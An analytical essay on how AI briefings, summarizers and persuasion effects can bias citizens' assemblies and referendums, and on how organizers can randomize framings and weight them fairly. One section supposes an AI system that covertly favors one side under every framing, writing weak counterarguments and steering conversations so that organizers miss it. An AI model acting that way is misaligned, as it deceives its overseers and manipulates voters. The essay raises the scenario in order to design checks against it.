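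Organizers can also vary the model by giving some members one company's system and the rest another's. The next section considers whether different models influence people differently, but they do differ in how easily the user's wording changes their answers. In the multiple-choice format, changing the terms made GPT-6 Luna switch sides in 20.9% of pairs, compared with no more than 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An assembly that uses two models should therefore have each model deliver each framing to the same number of members. Otherwise one framing might last longer only because the model delivering it was less sensitive to wording.

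### Checking what members received

If the briefing is fixed, the organizers can store the text each member saw and compare it with the approved version. Conversations all differ, so the organizers could instead save the transcripts, remove the labels that show the assigned framing, and have someone rate which side each AI answer favors.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used the median score of three AI judges for this kind of rating. On a sample of 200 answers from open-weight models, the median was within one point of the human rating 95% of the time and on the same side 80.5% of the time. That is good enough to compare the averages of two large groups, but not to show reliably what one particular member received. The judges agreed with one another less about the closed models' answers.

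The ratings would show whether the assigned framing lasted. For example, the opening messages might average 4.2 on a five-point scale in the pro-yes conversations and 1.8 in the pro-no conversations. If the averages were 3.3 and 2.9 by the tenth answer, most of the difference would have disappeared. It would also be useful to ask members which side their briefing favored, but a slant can influence people without anyone noticing it.

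When organizers publish results by framing, they should keep every member in their randomly assigned group, even if the conversation drifted from the assigned framing. Members who steer an AI toward their own views probably differ from those who don't. Regrouping members by the conversation they had would mix that difference with the effect of the framing.

### Members' statements as input

An AI system can also summarize the members' own statements. The model receives these statements in some order and may give more weight to some positions than to others, which is called input-order bias.

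*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested whether the order of source articles affects an AI's summary, using 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favor of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an overview of each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to be neutral and represent all sides fairly. The overviews were closest in meaning to the first article, whatever its stance, with no difference between the second and third. The effect was modest, and position had no significant effect on two other measures, shared wording and factual consistency.

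Summaries of longer inputs can leave people out altogether. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 debates from the European Parliament. They used another model to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared the result with the original speech. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two smaller models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, favored the end of the debate and left out many speakers in the middle. GPT-5 showed the least order bias. *PoSum-Bench*, by Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, also reports that models summarizing conversations tend to overemphasize the beginning or end and neglect the middle.

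The bias does not appear in every test. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions on ten public questions with 4,500 human judgments of AI summaries. An earlier version of the paper's abstract listed input order among the risks, but when two models summarized 500 or 1,000 comments at a time, a comment's position had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. One possible reason is that a short comment among a thousand gets little space wherever it appears, whereas one of three long articles can dominate an overview. An assembly of 100 falls between these cases, so its organizers would need to test their own summarizer.

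### Running the summarizer several times

The obvious remedy is to summarize the same statements in several orders. The organizers could cut the list into five blocks and rotate the blocks through five orders. Reversing the list is not enough, because a statement in the middle stays in the middle.

If a model summarizes the same material five times in different orders, someone then has to combine the summaries. Asking the model to merge them brings back the order problem, since the summaries also have to be given to it in some order. Keeping only the points that appear in at least three of the five could hurt minority views. If the model includes an argument only when it comes first, and it comes first in only one of the five orders, this rule will drop it. Keeping every point from all five avoids this but produces a longer text that somebody has to edit.

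In Song and colleagues' study, taking the most common of eight answers raised the six general-purpose models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.6 points over a single answer. Even when one of these models chose the same answer in all eight orders, it was wrong about a fifth of the time. Similarly, if every version of a summary omits the same argument, running more permutations won't reveal the omission.

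The order in which an AI judge sees summaries can affect which one it picks as best. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping the order of two unchanged responses reversed a judge's preference, so organizers should at least run each comparison in both orders. The judges' ratings may also be unreliable. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the correlation between general-purpose AI judges' ratings of summaries and human ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Members can check for themselves whether a summary includes what they said.

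Changing the steps of the task may work better than repeating it. Cunningham and colleagues had each model summarize every speech separately, then make separate lists of the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and finally combine the lists. This reduced the order bias in all five models, though the Claude models and GPT-5 represented the earliest speakers slightly less accurately than before. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias.

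Some distortions don't depend on order. Cunningham and colleagues found that summaries represented left-of-center parties better than others, and English speakers better than speakers of other languages. In the DeliberationBank study, all the models represented minority opinions less well than others. Across the ten questions, the average gap was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 for randomly picked groups of the same size.

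Randomizing what members see afterwards can't repair any of this. If the summarizer leaves out the one resident who warned about flooding, nobody will read the warning, however the organizers shuffle or frame the remaining points. A single summary for the whole assembly also reflects only one ordering of the statements. The organizers could instead shuffle the statements separately for each of ten tables and generate ten summaries. A warning overlooked in the middle of one list might then come first in another.

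### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, combines several of these stages. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, mostly with groups of about five people. Each member first wrote an opinion in private. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The members ranked the statements that did best in this simulated election, criticized the winner and ranked a set of revised versions. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time.

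Order matters both when the drafting model receives the opinions and when members read the statements before ranking them. Tessler and colleagues don't mention randomizing either order in their description of the group procedure, though they refer readers to supplementary material for further details of the system. So the article is not a clear precedent for shuffling.

Tessler and colleagues did control for a related problem. Members always saw the revised statements after the initial ones, so they might have preferred the revised ones just because those came later and had taken more effort. In a separate experiment with 245 people, members ranked statements from a version of the system that was given their criticisms alongside statements from a version that was not. They still preferred the statements that drew on the criticisms.

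Shuffling would be easy to add to a system like this. It already drafts many candidates, so it could put the members' opinions in a new random order before each draft. If the model favors whoever comes first, different candidates would then favor different people, and the members could choose among them by ranking them. With one fixed order, every candidate might favor the same person.

The organizers would also need to explain the arrangement. In a reply to the study, summarized in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may trust the Habermas Machine because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method. Members who learn that someone else's opinion came first in every draft might read the group statement more critically.

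## Influence that every version of the AI shares

Shuffling statements, rotating summaries and alternating opening messages can average out only the influences that differ between versions of the AI's output. Any influence that all the versions share still affects the count, because no version offsets it.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose 46% of voters in a referendum would vote yes without an AI briefing. A pro-yes framing raises support by 12 points, to 58%, and a pro-no framing lowers it by 4 points, to 42%. If half of the voters get each framing, the overall yes vote is 50%, which is 4 points higher than without the briefing.

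Each framing's effect is therefore a shared influence of +4, the average of the two effects, plus a presentation-specific influence of +8 or −8. With more framings or unequal weights, the shared influence s is

s = w(1) × e(1) + w(2) × e(2) + …

where e(1) is the first framing's effect on support and w(1) is the share of voters who receive it. The differences from s, weighted in the same way, always add up to zero. Averaging removes them from the expected result and leaves s.

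Now suppose that only 38% would vote yes without the AI, and that the two framings raise support by 20 and 4 points.

| | Smaller shared influence | Larger shared influence |
|---|---|---|
| Support without AI | 46% | 38% |
| Support under the pro-yes framing | 58% (+12) | 58% (+20) |
| Support under the pro-no framing | 42% (−4) | 42% (+4) |
| Pooled result | 50% (+4) | 50% (+12) |

Organizers who publish results by framing would report 58% and 42% in both cases. The gap is 16 points each time, so they can't use it to determine whether the AI has added 4 points to the yes vote or 12. In the second case even the pro-no framing raises the yes vote, and it looks like an opposing argument only because the other framing raises the yes vote more.

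A larger electorate reduces the random error from separate draws, but it does not reduce a 12-point shift shared by all voters. If the organizers knew the effect of each framing, they could sometimes choose weights that cancel the effects. In the first case, they could give the pro-no framing to three voters in four, since three losses of 4 points offset one gain of 12. In the second case, no weighting can cancel the effects because both are positive.

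In *The AI's Poker Face*, participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. On an 11-point scale, one assigned stance moved opinion 0.96 points toward feminism, and the opposing stance moved it 0.38 points away. An even mix of the two therefore has a shared influence of 0.29 points toward feminism, half the difference between the shifts. Conversations in which the model had no assigned stance also moved people toward feminism, so using an assistant with no instructions to take a side would not have removed the lean.

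Participants' impressions didn't reveal this influence either. The model softened or avoided disagreement with nearly everyone, which affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with how much their opinions changed.

### What a group without AI would add

The researchers could measure these shifts only because some participants recorded their own views aloud instead of talking to an AI. Organizers could likewise have a random group vote without the briefing. The difference between that group's yes share and the pooled yes share of the others would be an estimate of the shared influence.

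An assembly of 100 is far too small for this comparison. If 33 members went without the AI briefing, the estimate would have a standard error of more than 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point shift, the organizers would need about 2,450 people with the briefing and as many without it. A pilot survey of residents could be that large, and it would not leave a third of the assembly less prepared for the vote than the rest.

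The estimate also depends on what the comparison group does. In an experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support was 20.3 points higher among people who talked to the chatbots than among people who watched an unrelated video. But a short video of a human advocate also raised support by 13.5 points, so the chatbots' effect was 6.8 points when compared with that video.

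Neither a group that gets no briefing nor one that gets a printed briefing is a neutral standard. People without a briefing are still influenced by campaigns, news outlets and friends, and they may know little about the proposal. A printed briefing reflects its writer's choices. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) make the same point about Deliberative Polls in *DeliberationBench*, noting that the experts who choose the briefing materials cannot do so from a "view from nowhere." Comparison with a group without AI shows how much the AI changed the result relative to one particular alternative, but someone still has to argue that this alternative is the better starting point.

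### How far AI can move people

The shared influence can't be larger than the largest effect of any single framing, so research on persuasion roughly indicates its limits. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 0–100 scale before and after a text conversation. AI systems instructed to persuade raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Ordinary people recruited online raised it by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

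Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, the same as that of debaters who had practiced against it. Limiting the length of replies would therefore probably reduce the influence that every version shares, which randomization cannot do.

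An AI system with no instructions to persuade should change people's views less. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, the models' only instruction was to keep their names and makers secret. On US political issues, participants' answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. This average includes movement in both directions, so the net shift on a typical proposal was smaller.

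### Whether other models push the other way

Organizers might give members models from different companies and hope that the models' leanings offset one another. In the same experiment, each of the 4,088 US participants talked to one of six leading models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. About three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, which covered 65 proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

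Hewitt and colleagues tested each topic separately and found no significant overall difference between the models in their effect on people's beliefs. The models differed on one topic, US emissions targets (p = 0.01). But with 12 tests, there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that extreme even if the models are identical, and the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

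This doesn't prove that the models have equal effects. With so many combinations of model and topic, only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model. As a rough guide, if individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimated difference between two models on one proposal has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. A comparison this small would usually not detect a half-point difference on the 0–10 scale. To show that the models are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

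Larger samples do show differences, at least when models are told to persuade. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, with 6,157 people, chatbots argued against each participant's existing view on a higher minimum wage or the tuition policy. The table gives the change in percentage points for both issues together. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the net change in a group split evenly between opponents and supporters.

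| Model | Gain in support among opponents | Loss of support among supporters | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | +7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | +5.6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | +4.5 |

The four models were not equally persuasive, but they all had more effect when they argued for the liberal position. Dividing the participants among them would have left a net change of 5 to 6 points.

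The cause may lie in the study's design rather than in the models. Chen and colleagues didn't assign the sides at random, so the people who heard the liberal case differed from those who heard the conservative one, and may have been easier to persuade. The recruitment website or the choice of two issues could also explain the pattern. The explanation matters less to organizers than the result, because if a town's residents are easier to move in one direction, two equally strong briefings will still leave a net shift.

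The ranking of models also depends on their instructions. When simply told to persuade, GPT-5 had a larger effect than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (20.4 points against 17.4). When the models were told to rely on information, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 points and Claude's rose to 20.3. Two models that test as equal under one set of instructions may therefore differ under another.

### Similar texts and similar mistakes

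Studies of what models write also find a lot of overlap between models. *IssueBench* (2025) used about 2.5 million writing requests on political issues and found "strikingly similar biases" across eight models on the vast majority of issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to 107 policy proposals from Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text, and Grok differed most on topics such as migration, crime and gender. If an assembly discussed migration with both Claude and Grok, some of the models' leanings might therefore cancel out, but they probably wouldn't with Claude and Gemini.

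Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered an exam question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced agreement a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may offer less variety.

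Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. On average, they overestimated the chance that an event would happen by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively, so averaging their forecasts still leaves an overestimate of 11 points. The models' errors also had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging the three forecasts reduces the random part of the error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

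Exam questions and forecasts have right answers, which most political questions lack. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models a more open task, interpreting 15 fictional psychotherapy cases. They measured how much the texts differed in meaning, on a scale from 1 (all equivalent) to 16 (nothing in common). The average was 1.69, compared with 1.43 for 16 texts from a single model, so using 16 models instead of one added only a little variety.

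The figure of 1.43 is probably somewhat too high, because the single model's texts came from prompts that listed the possible therapies in different orders, while the 16 models all saw the same order in any one comparison. Vega-Barbas and colleagues also added this baseline after collecting the data. It is hard to say how low 1.69 is without human therapists' readings of the same cases, since any 16 texts about one patient will have a lot in common. Cases designed to allow several readings did not produce more variety than the others, which could mean the measure misses some differences of interpretation.

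### How much similarity to expect

All these comparisons need a standard for how much agreement is normal. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of standard can determine the conclusion. Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. If this were all we knew, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 62.5% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has an even chance on the rest, we would expect their results to match on 75% of questions, even though their mistakes on the harder questions are independent.

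When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. Their datasets included the leaderboard of 71 models. The forecasting result has a related weakness, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

Correcting for difficulty can also remove real similarity. A study has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard and the similarity disappears from the results. Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models did not seem especially alike when compared only with one another, but did once other companies' models were included. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible standard can explain away any pattern of agreement.

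The dispute is about whether models agree more than they should. Organizers have a simpler problem, because a mistake that all the models make will not cancel out, whether it comes from shared training data or from a hard question. The useful test for them is whether the models push the town's residents in opposite directions on the proposal.

### The invisible neighbor

Shared influence may also grow as people respond to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI models from five families to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. Other software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Models from different families shifted the posts in largely similar ways, for instance in favor of gun control and against atheism.

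A model's stated opinions poorly predicted how it would edit, with a correlation of only 0.41. On atheism, for example, the models expressed a favorable view when asked, but their edits tended to make posts less favorable to it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then built a mathematical model of a group whose members read one another's AI-edited texts. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight λ, and the edited opinions of the people they listen to, with weight 1 − λ. A high λ means a stubborn person. In the simplest version, the AI changes an opinion x into

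mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is between 0 and 1. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra neighbor whose opinion is always ν, which is why they describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor."

If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the final shift in the group's average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

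(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

For example, suppose an assembly's average opinion is 0.45, slightly against a proposal. Half of the members use an editing assistant with a neutral point of 0.9, and the other half use one with a neutral point of 0.6. If m is 0.9, a single edit raises the average opinion in the texts to 0.48, which is still slightly against. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, and the members' own average opinion crosses 0.5 in the fifth round and eventually settles at about 0.51. Using two versions only averages their influence, as if every member had a neighbor at 0.75.

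In simulations on the real connections among about 80,000 Twitter users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the size of the original bias. The users' starting opinions and levels of stubbornness were assumed. The multiplier could be much smaller in a real assembly, where members also talk face to face without an AI editing what they say and may exchange only a few rounds of written statements.

### When the bias doesn't reach people

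People who read a slanted text do not necessarily adopt its slant. Spiro looked for signs that the models' forecasting errors had spread to users of Metaculus, the forecasting website that supplied the questions. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the users' combined forecasts later moved toward the models' answers, but also toward the actual outcomes. After Spiro accounted for the movement toward the outcomes, the remaining movement toward the models' answers was small and not statistically significant.

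That is weak evidence of immunity. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Residents reading about an unfamiliar housing plan have more reason to defer to an AI.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters had already overestimated the same kinds of events as the models. This comparison is tentative because it covers only five categories of question. If the pattern holds more generally, some of the models' biases come from people. A group without AI would then share those biases, so comparing it with the groups that used AI would not reveal them.

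### When the shared part is information

Some shared influence may be worth keeping. If both briefings mention that a housing plan costs half as much as residents had assumed, support may rise under both. Averaging the results keeps that increase, as most people would want.

Hewitt and colleagues looked for this kind of influence by comparing AI conversations with four earlier Deliberative Polls on the same 65 proposals. Proposals that gained support after people deliberated together also tended to gain support after people talked to an AI. The relationship was statistically significant for both the US political issues and the questions about AI policy. It did not appear among participants who talked to an AI about travel, so using a chatbot did not produce it by itself.

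Hewitt and colleagues regard the result as a reason to think the influence is broadly desirable, though not as proof. Two sets of changes can be correlated but differ in size, so the correlation would be the same if the AI moved opinions on every proposal twice as far as deliberation does. Deliberation also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by an average of 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left the gap about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than human opponents would, but they didn't test this.

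Studies of persuasion disagree about the role of information. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI outperformed the debaters because it supplied more information more quickly. Chen and colleagues rated the strategies in 4,790 conversations and found no association between explicit evidence and changes of opinion. Urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, had the strongest association. Those strategies were not randomly assigned, so the associations may not be causal. Even if information accounts for most of the persuasion, 20 accurate facts in favor of a proposal and two against it would still give members a one-sided view.

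### An AI that favors one side under every framing

The shared influence described so far is unintended and comes from training or the audience, but an AI system could also aim for a particular result. Suppose it favors yes and can tell that half of the members will get a pro-yes briefing and half a pro-no one. It could write a strong case for yes and a weak case for no. The organizers would still have two correctly labeled briefings, a fair draw and a visible gap between the groups, as in the example where the framings add 20 and 4 points.

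The AI has more opportunity to exert this shared influence in a live conversation. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) distinguishes a conversation's opening message from its policy, the rules that determine each later reply from everything said so far. Randomizing the opening doesn't change the policy. After a pro-no opening, the same policy can lead a member back toward yes over the next ten replies. If that happens, the two groups might vote 58% and 56% in favor, when support without the AI would have been 46%. The organizers would see a gap of only 2 points and might conclude that the AI had hardly affected the vote.

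None of these experiments tested a model that had information about such a scheme and pursued one conclusion under every framing. Two studies in which researchers chose the model's goal do support parts of the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues show that such a model can move opinion by about 13 points, and they list AI systems with goals of their own among the dangers. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the topic and the country the AI appeared to come from. Participants' stated positions moved toward the AI's assigned position in every combination, though more slowly on political topics.

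The goal could also come from the company that runs the system. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X in which Grok adds context to posts. When they ran it with X's published instructions, Grok's comments backed pro-life posts about abortion more often than pro-choice ones. They then removed the four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant. If an assembly's AI had a similar instruction, every framing it wrote could have the same bias.

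Having another company's model check the briefings may not be enough. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' exam answers, the graders marked wrong answers as correct if they had made the same mistake. A model with the same political lean as the one that wrote the briefings might likewise rate them as balanced.

A better check is to ask the proposal's opponents to write their own briefing for a no vote, then test it alongside the AI's version in a pilot. If 42% of people vote yes after reading the AI's version and 26% do after reading the opponents' version, the AI may have made a weak case for no. Or the opponents may have exaggerated, so someone would have to check the claims in both briefings.

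## Who chooses the set of framings

If opponents of a proposal write their own briefing, someone still has to decide whether to include it and how many voters will read it. These decisions can change the result of a close vote even when every framing is accurate and no random draw is rigged.

Suppose that of 100 voters, 34 always vote yes, 41 always vote no and 25 follow the framing they receive. With one framing for each side, the expected yes vote is 34 + 12.5, or 46.5%, and the proposal fails. Now suppose someone adds a second pro-yes framing that differs from the first by only a few words. If all three framings are equally likely, each follower has a two-in-three chance of receiving a pro-yes one. The expected yes vote rises to 50.7% and the proposal passes, even though every voter still has the same chance of receiving each framing.

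If the pro-yes framings together have weight w, the expected yes vote is (34 + 25w)%. Whoever sets w can pick any expected result from 34% to 59%. The proposal passes if w is above 64%.

### Why framings have no complete set

The full list of presentation orders is symmetrical, so it favors no option. Organizers might try to do the same with framings by pairing each one that favors "yes" with its opposite. This works for some equivalent rewordings, such as "two-thirds are in favor" and "one-third are against." It is harder when framings differ in emphasis, because a framing can have several possible opposites. The counterpart of "the plan will house 300 families" could be the plan's cost, the loss of a park or the extra traffic, and each of these might change a different number of votes.

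Equal weights may not be neutral, because each argument's share depends on how someone has divided up the list. An argument about traffic gets one share if it is a single framing, and two if the organizers treat noise and congestion separately. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, study the same problem in benchmarks, which combine many tasks into one score for an AI model. They point out that equal weights could mean that the tasks are all equally different, all alike, or arranged symmetrically.

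Giving all the weight to the best framing doesn't solve the organizers' problem either. Goldin and Reck note that when defaults or the order of options affect choices, we have little reason to believe that any observed frame leads everyone to the option they prefer.

### One framing or two

Voting theorists call a voting rule "independent of clones" (Tideman, 1987) if adding a copy of an existing candidate doesn't change the outcome. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) applies this idea to a common way of training language models, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm learns a score for each answer. The standard algorithm gives an answer a higher score the more often people prefer it to the others in the data, so adding near-copies of one answer raises the scores of answers that usually beat it. The paper proposes giving less weight to answers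 that resemble others.

Procaccia and colleagues count two answers as near-copies only if they are close by some distance measure and everyone values them about equally. Framings need both tests too. "Forbid" and "not allow" mean almost the same thing, but they had very different effects in Rugg's 1941 survey, so an organizer shouldn't merge them just because their meanings are close.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method makes similar items share weight, without requiring a yes-or-no decision about what counts as a duplicate. Each item is a point with a zone of radius r around it, and similar items are close together. Every spot inside the zones carries the same weight, which is split equally among the items whose zones cover it. An item's weight is its share of the total, so items with overlapping zones split the weight of the overlap.

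Suppose the framings lie along a line. The two pro-yes framings are 1 unit apart, and the pro-no framing is 10 units from the nearer one. Each framing's zone has length 2r. If r is more than half a unit, the two pro-yes zones overlap and together cover 2r + 1, so their combined weight is (2r + 1)/(4r + 1).

| Distance r | Combined weight of the pro-yes framings | Expected yes vote |
|---|---|---|
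| 2 | 55.6% | 47.9% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.6 | 64.7% | 50.2% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 50.7% |

The proposal fails if r is 1 and passes if r is 0.6, so whoever sets r can still decide the outcome. Whoever picks the measure of distance can do the same, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave that choice to the user.

### Equal weight per camp

For a yes-or-no vote, the organizers can use a simpler rule that gives each camp half the weight and divides that half among the camp's framings. The expected yes vote in the example then stays at 46.5% whether the yes camp has one framing or twenty, provided its framings are equally persuasive.

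Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no rule can keep each group's total weight fixed, treat symmetrical items alike and also guarantee that near-identical items get nearly equal weights. Suppose the yes camp has half the total weight and three similar framings. If the framings are all equally far apart, each should get one-sixth. If two of them are almost identical, those two should split a quarter, and the third should get the other quarter. But when all three are very close together, a tiny edit can turn the first case into the second and move a framing from one-sixth to a quarter.

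They give up the fixed total. Keeping the total makes more sense in a vote, because the balance between the camps decides the result, and the division within a camp matters only if its framings differ in strength.

An opponent can exploit that exception. Suppose supporters of the proposal add a weak second framing to the no camp's half. All 25 followers vote no after the original pro-no framing, but 15 of them would still vote yes after the weak one. If the two framings share the no camp's half equally, the expected yes vote is 34 + 12.5 + 3.75, or 50.25%, and the proposal passes even though the camps have equal weight. Each camp therefore needs the right to decide what goes into its own half.

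### What voting advice tools show

Voting advice applications are websites that ask people about a few dozen policy statements and then show them which party is closest to their views. Their designers also have to choose from an unlimited supply of statements. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) tested how much that choice matters, using a Belgian tool from 2007 whose designers had cut a shortlist of 50 statements to 36. The paper used 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians' answers to all 50 statements to calculate what advice each person would have received from each of 500,000 random sets of 36.

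The Christian Democratic alliance was the best match for 5% of people under one set and 32% under another. The liberal alliance's share ranged from 0.3% to 23%. Most sets gave results much closer to the average than these extremes. For the Christian Democrats, the average was 16% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so about 95% of sets put them between 8% and 24%. A designer with the same data could search for an extreme set, which a random draw would rarely produce.

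Random selection also preserved any tilt in the shortlist. The socialist alliance was the best match for 39.2% of people on average, although it won 16.3% of the vote that year. This gap doesn't prove that the list was biased, since people also vote for reasons other than policy. *A perfect match?* (2014) compared the same tool's results with matches based on how near voters and parties were on a left-right scale, and found that the two were similar. Whether a set seems slanted may depend on what it is compared with, so anyone who calls it slanted has to state the comparison.

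Political scientists from four universities had balanced the shortlist by topic and direction, and the parties had accepted the statements. These are the usual checks, but Walgrave and colleagues note that designers don't systematically look at how the choice of statements affects how often each party is recommended. Approving statements one at a time can't show their combined effect, so organizers of an AI briefing should test the whole set of framings as well as each one.

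### The same problem in conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, researchers ask people to choose between two invented profiles, such as candidates for office. A computer randomly assigns each candidate's attributes, such as age, party and policies. The researchers can then estimate the effect of one attribute, averaged over all the others. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) shows that this average depends on how often each kind of profile appears. In 88% of the political science articles it reviewed, all the values of a given attribute were equally likely.

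A reanalysis examined an experiment in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates. Equal weights had made two-thirds of the Republican candidates pro-choice or neutral on abortion, but only 3 of the 296 Republicans in the US Congress used for comparison held either position. With equal weights, being a woman reduced a congressional candidate's support by only 0.09 percentage points. It reduced support by 1.98 points when profiles were weighted to resemble real Republican politicians, and increased it by 5.69 points when they were weighted to resemble real Democrats.

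For presidential candidates, the weights barely mattered, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes. The weights in an AI briefing likewise wouldn't matter if every framing produced the same vote. But in the example, the two sides' framings produce votes of 59% and 34%, so every 4 points of weight moved from one side to the other changes the result by 1 point.

De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend matching the weights to the real world where possible, and checking results under several alternative weightings where no real-world weights exist. Organizers could give each argument the weight it has in local news or campaign leaflets, but this would pass on the advantage of whichever side has more money or better access to the press.

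An assembly has to commit to one set of weights before it votes, but its organizers can do the same check afterwards. If they publish the yes share under each framing, anyone can calculate the tipping point. If a proposal fails at equal weights and would need a pro-yes weight of 64% to pass, the result is fairly safe. If the tipping point were 52%, the choice of weights would have decided the vote. In an assembly of 100 people, the estimate of the tipping point would be rough.

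### Who could control the set

There seems to be little direct evidence about who would choose framings most fairly, apart from experience with voting advice tools. How a set is likely to be slanted depends on who controls it, and so do the checks against slanting.

An AI system can write a hundred framings in minutes, so its developer could fill the set with near-copies that favor one side. Fixing each side's total weight in advance removes the advantage of adding copies. The system could still write a weak case for one side, so the organizers also need a version written by that side's supporters for comparison. They should also keep the prompts and every draft, including rejected ones. If the system wrote five good arguments about flooding and the developer dropped all five, no one could tell from the final set alone.

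A sponsor, such as a council that wants its housing plan approved, may be able to bias the outcome using only accurate framings. It could commission ten for each side, test all twenty on residents, and keep the strongest for yes and the weakest for no. The pair would look balanced to anyone who hadn't seen the other eighteen. Publishing the full list and every test result would expose the selection. Drawing the final framings at random from the full list would prevent it, though any bias in the list would remain.

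Competition gives sponsors of voting advice tools a reason to be fair. Walgrave and colleagues argue that a partisan newspaper's tool would fail to attract undecided voters looking for neutral help. A council running a referendum has less of this incentive, because residents who distrust its briefing can't choose a different referendum.

The opposing camps know their own arguments best and are motivated to find faults in the other side's. If they write the framings, the main risks are exaggeration and unequal skill, since one camp may be able to afford professional writers. Each camp could check the other's factual claims, and a pilot could test whether one side's framing is far more persuasive. A large difference might only mean that one side has the better case, so it should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic correction.

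One side can also gain weight by splitting into several camps. Supporters might register as "Yes for Homes" and "Yes for Jobs" and claim a third of the weight each, which would recreate the original problem with organizations instead of framings. In a yes-or-no vote, the organizers can prevent this by giving each answer half the weight, however many groups support it. Five housing plans may not divide so simply, particularly if two are nearly the same. Shared donors or staff would be one sign that two camps are really one.

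In some countries, parties can veto statements in a voting advice tool or negotiate their wording. A veto protects a party from misleading descriptions, but it also lets the party remove accurate framings that hurt it. The organizers could require parties to give a reason for each veto, such as a factual error, and publish that reason.

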